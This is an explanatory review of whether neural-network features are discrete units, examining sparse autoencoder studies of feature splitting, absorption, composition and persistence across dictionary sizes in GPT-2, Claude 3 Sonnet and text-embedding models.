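# Are the features found in neural networks discrete units, or does their number depend on how finely the network is decomposed?

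## What a feature is, and what it would mean for features to be discrete

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by breaking it into parts a person can understand. Neurons, the most obvious parts, are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have looked for a better unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being about dogs or in French.

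A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activity of the network being studied from a few active units at a time. The researcher chooses the number of units before training. A larger autoencoder learns more units, and often finer ones. For example, a small autoencoder had one unit for base64 (a way of writing data as characters), while one eight times the size had three. The network may have a fixed set of features, with larger autoencoders uncovering more of them. Or there may be no fixed set, and the number of features may depend on how finely someone chooses to divide the network's activity.

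### Activations as sums of directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers. This list is the layer's activation, and if it has *d* entries it is a point, or vector, in a space of *d* dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by an intensity:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

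Here *x* is the activation, *M* is the number of features, *a*₁ is the first feature's direction, and *z*₁ is that feature's intensity, meaning how strongly it is present in the text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory would all have positive intensities. Nearly every other feature would have an intensity of zero.

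*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the activation is such a sum. The second is that a linear probe can recover each intensity, meaning that each feature has some vector whose inner product with the activation is roughly that feature's intensity. The vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that writes it. For example, if the directions for "cat" and "happy" lean towards each other, a probe for "cat" still works perfectly if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction, even though it then doesn't point along the "cat" direction.

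Garg and colleagues also define a feature as a function of the text alone, so features exist whether or not any model represents them. Nobody could count features defined this way, because a text can have endlessly many properties. The question of whether features are discrete applies only to the properties that the network represents.

A network may have a great many features. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and the layers that researchers study typically have between a few hundred and a few thousand dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by letting the directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, which means that a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is active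 on few inputs. For example, two features can share a single line, with one pushing the activation to the right of zero and the other to the left. If they are seldom active together, a decoder that discards negative values can recover each of them almost perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear decoder fails to recover half or more of the variance of each feature.

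Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues note another possible cause. If feature directions were all at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neurons' axes, every neuron would respond to several features even though no two directions overlapped.

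Superposition removes the easiest way of determining the number of features. If features had to be at right angles, a layer with 512 neurons could hold at most 512 of them. Garg and colleagues prove that when features can overlap, a width of the order of *k*² log *M* is enough to store *M* features and read each one linearly, provided that no more than *k* are active at once. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, so researchers can infer almost nothing about how many features a layer contains from its size.

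Having more directions than dimensions also makes the decomposition ambiguous, because the same activation can be written as a sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. The same is true of a point in a plane when three directions are given. Choosing one sum requires a further criterion, and the usual candidate is sparsity, which favors sums with few terms.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

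A sparse autoencoder puts that preference into practice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function σ whose outputs are never negative and mostly zero. The result, *f*(*x*), has one number for each latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder. The decoder multiplies each number by its latent's vector, called the decoder direction, then sums the results and another offset to produce a reconstruction of the activation. The set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary size.

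A latent is something the autoencoder learned, and researchers dispute whether it corresponds to a feature of the network. The two are easy to confuse because the decoder's output is a sum of scaled directions, the same form that the linear representation hypothesis gives to activations. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use the word "feature" for both.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss as small as possible:

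$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and it rewards accuracy. This term alone would not identify features, because a dictionary could bring it to zero by copying each coordinate of the activation, with one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. The second term rewards sparsity. *S* measures how much latent activity the reconstruction uses, and the researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the loss weighs sparsity against accuracy. (Some versions add a third term to revive latents that never fire.) Neither of the two main terms measures whether people can interpret a latent or how later layers of the network use the activation, so any interpretability is a by-product of training.

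There are two main ways to enforce sparsity. The older one, an L1 penalty, sets *S* to the sum of the latents' activation values, so a latent firing at strength 4 adds twice as much to the penalty as one firing at strength 2. With this penalty alone, the autoencoder could halve every activation value, double the length of every decoder direction, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one. The penalty still pushes activation values below what an accurate reconstruction needs, because it grows with activation strength.

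The other way is to cap the number of active latents. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. This doesn't penalise strong activations, but it uses the same *k* for simple and complex inputs. Later variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK applies the cap to a whole batch of inputs together, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength.

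An L1 penalty and a cap of *k* active latents both favour merging things that occur together, though not to the same degree. Suppose a network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with an activity of about 1.41, so its L1 penalty is lower. If the two directions nearly coincided, the merged latent would need an activity of nearly 2, and merging would barely reduce the penalty. Under a cap, merging makes room for one more active latent whatever the angle.

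The resolution of the decomposition, or how finely an autoencoder divides the activations, depends on two settings that the researcher chooses, the dictionary size and the sparsity. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. There is no accepted score for deciding when to stop increasing the resolution. Reconstruction error doesn't provide a stopping point, because in the series that Leask and colleagues trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, it fell with every doubling of the dictionary from 768 latents to 98,304. Bricken and colleagues looked for another single measure of success and report finding none they were happy with.

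### Canonical units

If features are discrete in the sense used here, there is a list of them, and its length is a fact about the network. Leask and colleagues make this idea more precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if there is no equally good alternative, complete if it includes every feature needed to account for the network, and atomic if no unit divides into smaller meaningful ones. The word "meaningful" is necessary because any vector is a sum of other vectors, so whether a unit is atomic depends on whether its parts stand for anything.

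The conditions can fail separately, and some failures matter more than others. A small dictionary may be incomplete even if the network has a definite number of features. Failures of uniqueness or atomicity count more against a fixed number. If two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well with different latents, or if latents keep splitting into further meaningful pieces, the count begins to look like a product of the method.

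Three patterns in particular have raised that suspicion. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller dictionary. For example, "mathematics" splits into "geometry" and "topology". In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction in those cases. For example, a "dog" latent does not fire on labradors. In composition, one latent represents a conjunction of features that the dictionary could have represented separately. The standard example is "blue square".

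### The network and the tool

None of these patterns can yet be attributed to the network itself. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that when an autoencoder behaves strangely, the cause may lie in the network or in a distortion that the autoencoder imposes. Whether the network has determinate units is therefore a separate question from whether the method finds them.

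Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, so that it has six features by construction. A dictionary of six latents can learn exactly these features, and it uses two latents for every picture. A dictionary of nine can learn one latent for each combination of colour and shape. It reconstructs the activations just as well with only one latent per picture, so training for sparsity favours it. Counting latents would therefore give six units with the first dictionary and nine with the second, although the network has six features in both cases.

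A method can also return discrete units where none exist. A procedure that divides a smooth range of temperatures into ten bands will return ten bands, and may return the same ten every time, even though the temperatures themselves have no such divisions. A method may also find structure in the activations that the network cannot use. Bricken and colleagues had this risk in mind when they chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful algorithms. An autoencoder resembles a network's own layers, so it should extract roughly what the next layer could.

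Some ambiguity is in the data itself, so no algorithm can remove it. Peng and colleagues point out that if two features were active on exactly the same inputs, no one could use those inputs to separate them.

### Four positions

Researchers have taken four broad positions. These positions don't all address the same question, and a person could hold more than one.

The most hopeful view is that a large enough dictionary finds the true units. Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the method would return an ideal set of features if the dictionary size were unlimited. They supposed that many of these features lie in tight clusters of similar directions, which a smaller dictionary summarizes with broader latents. On this view, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems to. They did not claim that networks are really made of features, and left open the possibility that features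 are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

Peng and colleagues revived the idea in 2026 in a more precise form. They assume a definite set of "atomic" features and derive mathematically that larger dictionaries, given suitable sparsity, recover more of them, starting with those most common in the training data. Even a small dictionary should then contain some atomic features, along with mixtures that a larger dictionary will separate. They also expect a broad latent that disappears through splitting to return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the related narrower latents.

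Leask and colleagues think no dictionary size is privileged. Small dictionaries miss information, large ones contain compositions, and they think no dictionary in between is both complete and atomic. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task. Their claim is about sparse autoencoders, and they say they are uncertain whether the network has canonical units that some other method might find.

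Dorrell argues that much of the odd behaviour follows from the autoencoder's objective. A labrador is always a dog, and under the L1 loss a dictionary cannot be optimal if it has separate latents for the two and the "dog" latent is active whenever the "labrador" latent is (unless both point in the same direction). Splitting and absorption both avoid this arrangement, and the autoencoder will do one or the other even if the network represents "dog" and "labrador" side by side. So splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. The argument does not support a fixed set of features either, because Dorrell also argues that the objective favours ever finer division as the dictionary grows. Dorrell considers it unclear whether the linear representation hypothesis is an accurate account of networks at all.

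The last position, held by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and their co-workers among others, is that some units are not single directions. Leask and colleagues cite their finding that a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week forms a cycle. If the network represents the week as a loop, the natural unit may be the loop, and the number of latents an autoencoder uses for it may have no significance. Peng and colleagues dispute this inference, arguing that a few atomic features whose intensities rise and fall together are enough to produce such shapes.

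## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

### From one base64 latent to three

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same layer of a small language model. They found that latents formed clusters of similar directions and that larger dictionaries had larger clusters, a pattern they named feature splitting. For example, the smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on all base64 text. The middle dictionary had three base64 latents, and the largest had many more.

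The three latents in the middle dictionary covered about the same text as the single one had, so it wasn't obvious why there should be three. Two were easy to tell apart because one responded more strongly to letters and the other to digits. This distinction probably arises because language models process text in chunks called tokens. Neighbouring digits go into a single token, so the token after a digit token is not another digit, and the digit latent gives digits much less support as the next token. The third latent was harder to explain. It responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row, so the researchers checked whether it fired on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. Its strongest examples did contain stretches that decode to plain text characters (ASCII), while none of the strongest examples for the other two latents did.

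Other latents split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. The 16,384-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in machine-learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Another dictionary had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the", each in a different context.

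Latents merged as well as split, and Bricken and colleagues call the pattern "more complex than a tree". For example, a latent for "the" in mathematics can descend from both a latent for "the" and a latent for mathematics. The researchers suggest that such latents may form a two-dimensional family, with token and context as its coordinates. A hundred tokens and a hundred contexts make two hundred units if the network represents tokens and contexts separately, and ten thousand if each pairing is a unit.

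To explain the clusters, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". They supposed that the directions in a cluster are close because the features have similar effects. For instance, several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them should predict a space and then a capital letter.

The conjecture also explains why some latents in the smallest dictionary fired on a single token, such as a word-initial "P", every time it appeared. These latents were puzzling because the network could have handled such a token with simple statistics about which token follows which, without using this layer. In larger dictionaries, many latents for "P" in particular contexts replaced the single "P" latent. The small dictionary had apparently combined them.

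There is some reason to think the finer distinctions belong to the network. The autoencoder's training doesn't depend on how the network uses the activations, so if narrower latents have different and appropriate effects on the network's predictions, the difference must come from the network. The network therefore probably treats digits and letters in base64 differently. But this doesn't show that it has a separate unit for each, since someone who cut a smooth range of temperatures into ever narrower bands would also keep finding differences between the bands' effects.

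The fact that people can interpret the narrower latents is also weak evidence that they are discrete units of the network. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Korznikov and co-workers (2026) froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder close to them, and trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

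### Chemical elements in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from halfway through the network. Here larger dictionaries seemed to have new latents as well as split versions of old ones. According to Leask and colleagues' summary, a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Anthropic names lithium as one of the elements.

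It is hard to say whether a lithium latent is an addition or a subdivision. If the smaller dictionary had a latent for chemistry in general, the lithium latent could count as a subdivision of it. Another case from the same dictionaries looks more like splitting. Peng and colleagues point out that in the largest dictionary, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, while a smaller dictionary has a broader San Francisco latent in the same area.

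The number of live latents also grew less than the total size of these dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this count, 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues treated the dead latents as a training problem and expected better procedures to reduce their number, though they could also be a sign that the supply of features was running out.

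### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues wanted to measure how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one. Their method, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that an autoencoder's output is a plain sum with one term for each latent. A researcher can therefore mix terms from two dictionaries:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j \in B} g_j(x)\,e_j$$

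The set *A* contains latents from the smaller dictionary, and *B* contains latents from the larger one. Each latent keeps its activation value (*f* or *g*) and decoder direction (*d* or *e*). The offset *b* is a weighted average of the two dictionaries' offsets, which are nearly identical.

The procedure starts with the whole smaller dictionary and inserts one latent from the larger one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace the latents in the smaller dictionary that already represented the same information.

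Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use the angle between decoder directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find its highest similarity to any latent in the smaller one. When they inserted the latents of a 1,536-latent dictionary one at a time into a 768-latent dictionary, latents whose highest similarity was below 0.7 tended to lower the error, while those above 0.7 tended to raise it, so they set the boundary between novel and reconstruction latents at 0.7. In a different language model the change came at 0.4, so they used 0.4 there, which makes the share of novel latents hard to compare between the two models.

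The last step is to swap the reconstruction latents. Leask and colleagues link a latent in one dictionary to a latent in the other whenever their similarity is above the threshold, which sorts the latents into connected groups. In a simple case of feature splitting, the group contains one latent from the smaller dictionary and two from the larger. The researchers then replace the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger dictionary's, group by group, until the smaller dictionary has turned into the larger one.

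They did this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 to 98,304 latents. All eight use the same sparsity penalty and average between 35 and 44 active latents, so size varies while sparsity stays roughly constant. As a check, they repeated the analysis on two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent one. Some latents would fail to match between any two training runs, but when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a match. Random variation between training runs therefore explains only a small part of the 43%.

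One of the 657 latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Both dictionaries have a higher error on inputs where this latent fires than on other inputs, but the increase is 0.59 in the smaller dictionary and 0.29 in the larger one. The 657 latents show a similar pattern on average, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary had missed something.

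Inserting all of these latents lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower, so insertion closes about half of the gap, but it also increases the number of active latents per input. The swaps mainly affect sparsity, because the larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents to represent the same information. Leask and colleagues are less consistent about how swaps affect the error, reporting both that it falls on average along the path from one dictionary to the next and that swaps generally increase it.

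### What a novel latent shows

The "make sure" case is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but we would also expect them to be incomplete if the network had a fixed set of features.

The reconstruction latents are more relevant to the question. Leask and colleagues found that some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent information the smaller one already captured, with several latents replacing one. If dictionaries uncovered a fixed list of features, a latent that was already right would carry over unchanged, and the extra latents would represent features not yet found. Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger dictionaries that are each close to several latents in a smaller one. This suggests that these latents are composites, which they tested by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first.

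"Novel" is also a less clean label than it sounds. Suppose a broad latent points along *p*, and a narrower one points along *p* + *c*, where *c* is specific to the narrower case and at right angles to *p*. The cosine between the two latents is

$$\frac{|p|}{\sqrt{|p|^2 + |c|^2}}$$

and it drops below 0.7 once *c* is slightly longer than *p*. A narrow latent then counts as novel even though it is a subdivision of the broad one.

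This happens in practice. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In one series, the 512-latent dictionary has a latent for words that begin with "a", and the 2,048-latent dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". They break these directions down into components. Based on the components they list, the "ab" latent has a cosine of about 0.4 with the broad "a" latent, so it would count as novel under a threshold of 0.7. Some of Leask and colleagues' 657 latents may be subdivisions of this kind, but the count alone can't show how many.

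### How many latents persist

Leask and colleagues look for features in the larger dictionary that are missing from the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues look for features in the smaller dictionary that also appear in the larger one. If Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features is right, a good part of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096. The texts were roughly 90 million questions, answers and passages from 13 datasets. For each model they trained nine TopK dictionaries, each twice the size of the one before, from 512 latents to 131,072. They also raised the number of latents active per text, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

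Two directions match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and each latent can match at most one latent in the other dictionary. Peng and colleagues call a latent persistent only if it has a match in every larger dictionary. The table gives their results for three of the sizes. The last column comes from a control in which they trained a second Gemini dictionary of the same size from a different random seed.

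| Size of dictionary | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second Gemini dictionary of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) | 17,856 (54.5%) |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the figure of about 70%, which comes from the 4,096-latent dictionaries and is the highest of the three. It is still striking, because the largest dictionary is 32 times the size of these, and few of the original latents should have survived if every latent had kept dividing.

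Most of the drop at 32,768 latents comes from inconsistency between training runs rather than from feature splitting. Only 54.5% of the Gemini latents at that size have a match in a second dictionary of the same size, and 48.5% have one in both of the larger dictionaries, so increasing the size lowers the match rate by only six percentage points more than retraining alone. The failures at this size are therefore weak evidence about whether the network has determinate units. At 512 latents, the change in dictionary size accounts for most of the loss, because 91.8% of the latents have a match in a second dictionary of the same size but only 59.2% persist in larger ones.

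Resolution depends on sparsity as well as size, and in this series the two change together. Peng and colleagues tried to separate them by retraining some of the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents per text and comparing them with the same larger dictionaries as before. At 4,096 latents, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. They conclude that it is reasonable to allow more active latents as the dictionary grows.

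In the control, the two 4,096-latent Gemini dictionaries, one with 32 active latents and the other with 128, share only 72.0% of their directions. Changing the sparsity at a fixed size altered about as many latents as increasing the size did. This sensitivity to sparsity makes the theory harder to test, because it guarantees recovery only at a suitable sparsity. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a way to tell when they have chosen the right sparsity.

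This is consistent with the 657 novel latents, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still consist largely of new ones. The GPT-2 figures can't be converted into a persistence rate. The other 879 latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary each had a match in the smaller one, but several could match the same latent, so the count doesn't determine how many of the smaller dictionary's 768 latents survived.

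### How close a match has to be

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so a cosine this high is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is a loose standard for identity. It can make a subdivision look novel, and it can also make a broad latent count as persistent when only a piece of it remains. The second error occurs when the shared part of a narrow latent is at least as long as its specific part, because the narrow latent then matches the broad one.

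Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activation values across all the texts, again with a threshold of 0.7, which is a useful check on the comparison of directions. By this measure, 59.7% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary persist, and 66.4% in the Nemotron one, both lower than the figures for directions. These percentages may be slightly too low, because the researchers computed exact correlations only for likely pairs.

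A correlation threshold of 0.7 is not very strict either. Suppose a narrow latent fires on a fraction *q* of the broad latent's texts, always at the same strength, and nowhere else. If both are rare, their correlation is roughly √*q*. A narrow latent that fires on half of the broad one's texts would therefore still match it. If the broad latent split evenly into three, each piece would have a correlation of about 0.58 and would not match. With an even split into 32 pieces, the correlation would be about 0.18.

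So the test can't rule out that a persistent latent has lost up to half of its range, but it does make it unlikely that most latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries broke into many small pieces. This is evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only make finer divisions.

### Broad latents and the long tail

Peng and colleagues offer a second argument that features do not divide endlessly. They measured how common each latent is by the share of texts on which it fires above a fixed level. The larger dictionaries had about as many common latents as the smaller ones, but more rare ones. For contrast, they ran k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres. Increasing the number of groups made the groups smaller.

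Part of this contrast follows from how the two methods work, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. K-means assigns each text to exactly one group, so the average group has to shrink as the number of groups rises. The average latent also has to activate on a smaller share of texts, because a text can activate no more than 128 latents in the largest dictionary. But one text can activate several latents, so a broad latent for food can remain in use alongside narrow ones for cheese and cheddar. The method doesn't force broad latents to remain, so the fact that they do is still informative.

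More common latents are also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. The association is weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The evidence is weakest for the rare latents. The persistent latents from the 4,096-latent dictionaries are equal in number to only about 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary. Starting from the 32,768-latent dictionaries raises the share to 12% for Gemini and 10% for Nemotron. Someone who believes in a fixed stock of features will expect the rest of the largest dictionary's latents to reappear in a still larger one, while a sceptic will expect many of them to split. The experiment included no larger dictionary, so it could not test either expectation.

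A latent that persists at every dictionary size is not necessarily atomic, since it could be a mixture of two features that nearly always occur together.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to language models that generate text. An embedding model's final output is a vector that describes a whole passage, whereas a layer inside a text generator produces a vector for every token, which later layers use in further computation. Many of the splits that Bricken and colleagues found, such as letters and digits in base64, concern single tokens and help to predict the next one. Such distinctions are less useful in a vector for a whole passage. Peng and colleagues suggest the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

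### Reconstruction error as dictionaries grow

In the series of GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, reconstruction error keeps falling as the dictionaries grow, but the gains shrink. The first doubling in size lowered the error by 18% and the last by 6%. This slowdown might hint at a finite number of features, larger than any dictionary tested.

Shi and colleagues review two efforts to fit a curve to this kind of decline. Joshua Engels and co-workers (2025) studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the Gemma model above. They found that the share of the variance in the activations that a dictionary of *n* latents leaves unexplained is roughly

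$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the second term by about a fifth. The first term is a floor, so if the curve continued, even a very large dictionary would leave about 19% unexplained. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes Engels and colleagues measured, and that other methods might get below it.

Leo Gao and co-workers (2025) fitted a curve of the same shape to GPT-2 Small and ran a control on random noise with the same number of dimensions. Larger dictionaries helped much less on the noise, where the exponent was about −0.04 instead of −0.26. Doubling the dictionary size removed about 3% of the reducible error for noise and about 16% for GPT-2. Larger dictionaries must therefore be capturing some real structure in the activations.

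The curve doesn't reveal whether that structure comes in discrete units. Suppose that it does, that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−α, and that a dictionary of *n* latents captures the *n* most common features. If each missing feature adds error in proportion to its frequency, the remaining error is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

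With α at about 1.32, this gives the exponent that Engels and co-workers found. The curve would depart from this form only as *n* approached the total number of features, which could be far larger than any dictionary trained so far. But covering a smooth surface with small flat pieces also produces an error that falls as a power of the number of pieces, even though the surface has no fixed total number of pieces.

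Engels and co-workers found another pattern that doesn't fit well with the idea that enlarging a dictionary mostly adds features the smaller one missed. According to Shi and colleagues, the inputs that a small dictionary reconstructs badly are largely the same ones that a larger dictionary reconstructs badly. If the new latents mainly stood for whole missing features, many of these inputs should have become easy to reconstruct, as the text with "make sure" partly did in GPT-2.

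## Breaking latents down into other latents

### Why larger dictionaries merge features

Some latents in large dictionaries lie close to several latents in smaller ones, which suggests that they are combinations of those latents. The coloured shapes example shows why a larger dictionary might learn combinations. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and have equal intensities, representing a blue square with one "blue square" latent gives an L1 penalty 29% lower than using separate "blue" and "square" latents. Colour and shape are independent in this example, so merging can lower the penalty even if blue squares aren't especially common.

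The number of combinations limits how far merging can go. Ten properties with three values each need 30 separate latents, but they have 59,049 full combinations. Varying intensities also count against it. If "blue" has intensity *a* and "square" has intensity *b*, a latent that points halfway between them leaves a squared error of at least

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

With intensities of 1 and 0.5, this is a tenth of the activation's squared length. Merging therefore works best for features whose intensities rise and fall together.

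### Decomposing the latents of GPT-2

To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. It represents each latent's direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". Several of the same researchers had introduced the method a year earlier in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to a dictionary of 49,152 latents from the language model GPT-2 Small. That meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses about four of them per latent.

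One latent fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represent science and scientists (with a strength of 0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words that start with a capital E (0.19). Bussmann and colleagues point out that electricity is an odd match for a physicist known for relativity, but that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, so the meta-SAE apparently used the nearest common one. The latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

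Not every meta-latent has a clear meaning, so Leask and colleagues tested how informative the decompositions are. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were latents picked at random. It shows that the meta-latents are about the right subject, but not that they are specific enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for Edison.

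The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Copying 2,304 of the 49,152 directions would explain less than 5%, so most of the 55% must come from structure that the latents share.

Many meta-latents also closely match latents in an ordinary dictionary of similar size, the GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary small dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are compositions of features that smaller dictionaries already found, though less precisely.

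However, the two sets of units group the large dictionary's latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents that share a meta-latent, and separately linked latents that are close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. They set the threshold so that both methods gave the same number of links, and only 28.92% of the links coincided. So even if the large dictionary's latents are compositions, the two methods often give different results for which latents share a part.

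### The molecular model

Peng and colleagues run the analysis in the opposite direction. They treat the 131,072 latents of their largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features and write the latents of smaller dictionaries as sums of these. They call the sums "molecules".

A latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fires on the word "transform" in mathematics, on electrical transformers and on the *Transformers* films. The researchers reconstructed its direction from 17 latents of the largest dictionary, which left about 5% of its squared length unexplained. A general "transform" latent has by far the largest coefficient (0.68). The published illustration also shows latents for the film franchise (0.20), change (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and sequences of geometric transformations (0.06), but omits the other twelve. The small dictionary's latent is therefore mostly one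 of the large dictionary's latents, with smaller contributions from related ones.

The model could also explain feature splitting. Suppose the network has atomic features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", with directions at right angles to each other, and every relevant text activates "pet" and either "cat" or "dog". The autoencoder's best solution depends on how many latents it can use for these features.

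| Latents for the family | What they represent | Active on a text about a cat | Reconstruction of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with some "cat" and "dog" | 1 | "pet" + ½ "cat" + ½ "dog" |
| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | 1 | exact |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | 2 | exact |

With two latents, nothing fires on both cats and dogs, so the "pet" latent seems to have vanished. It comes back with three.

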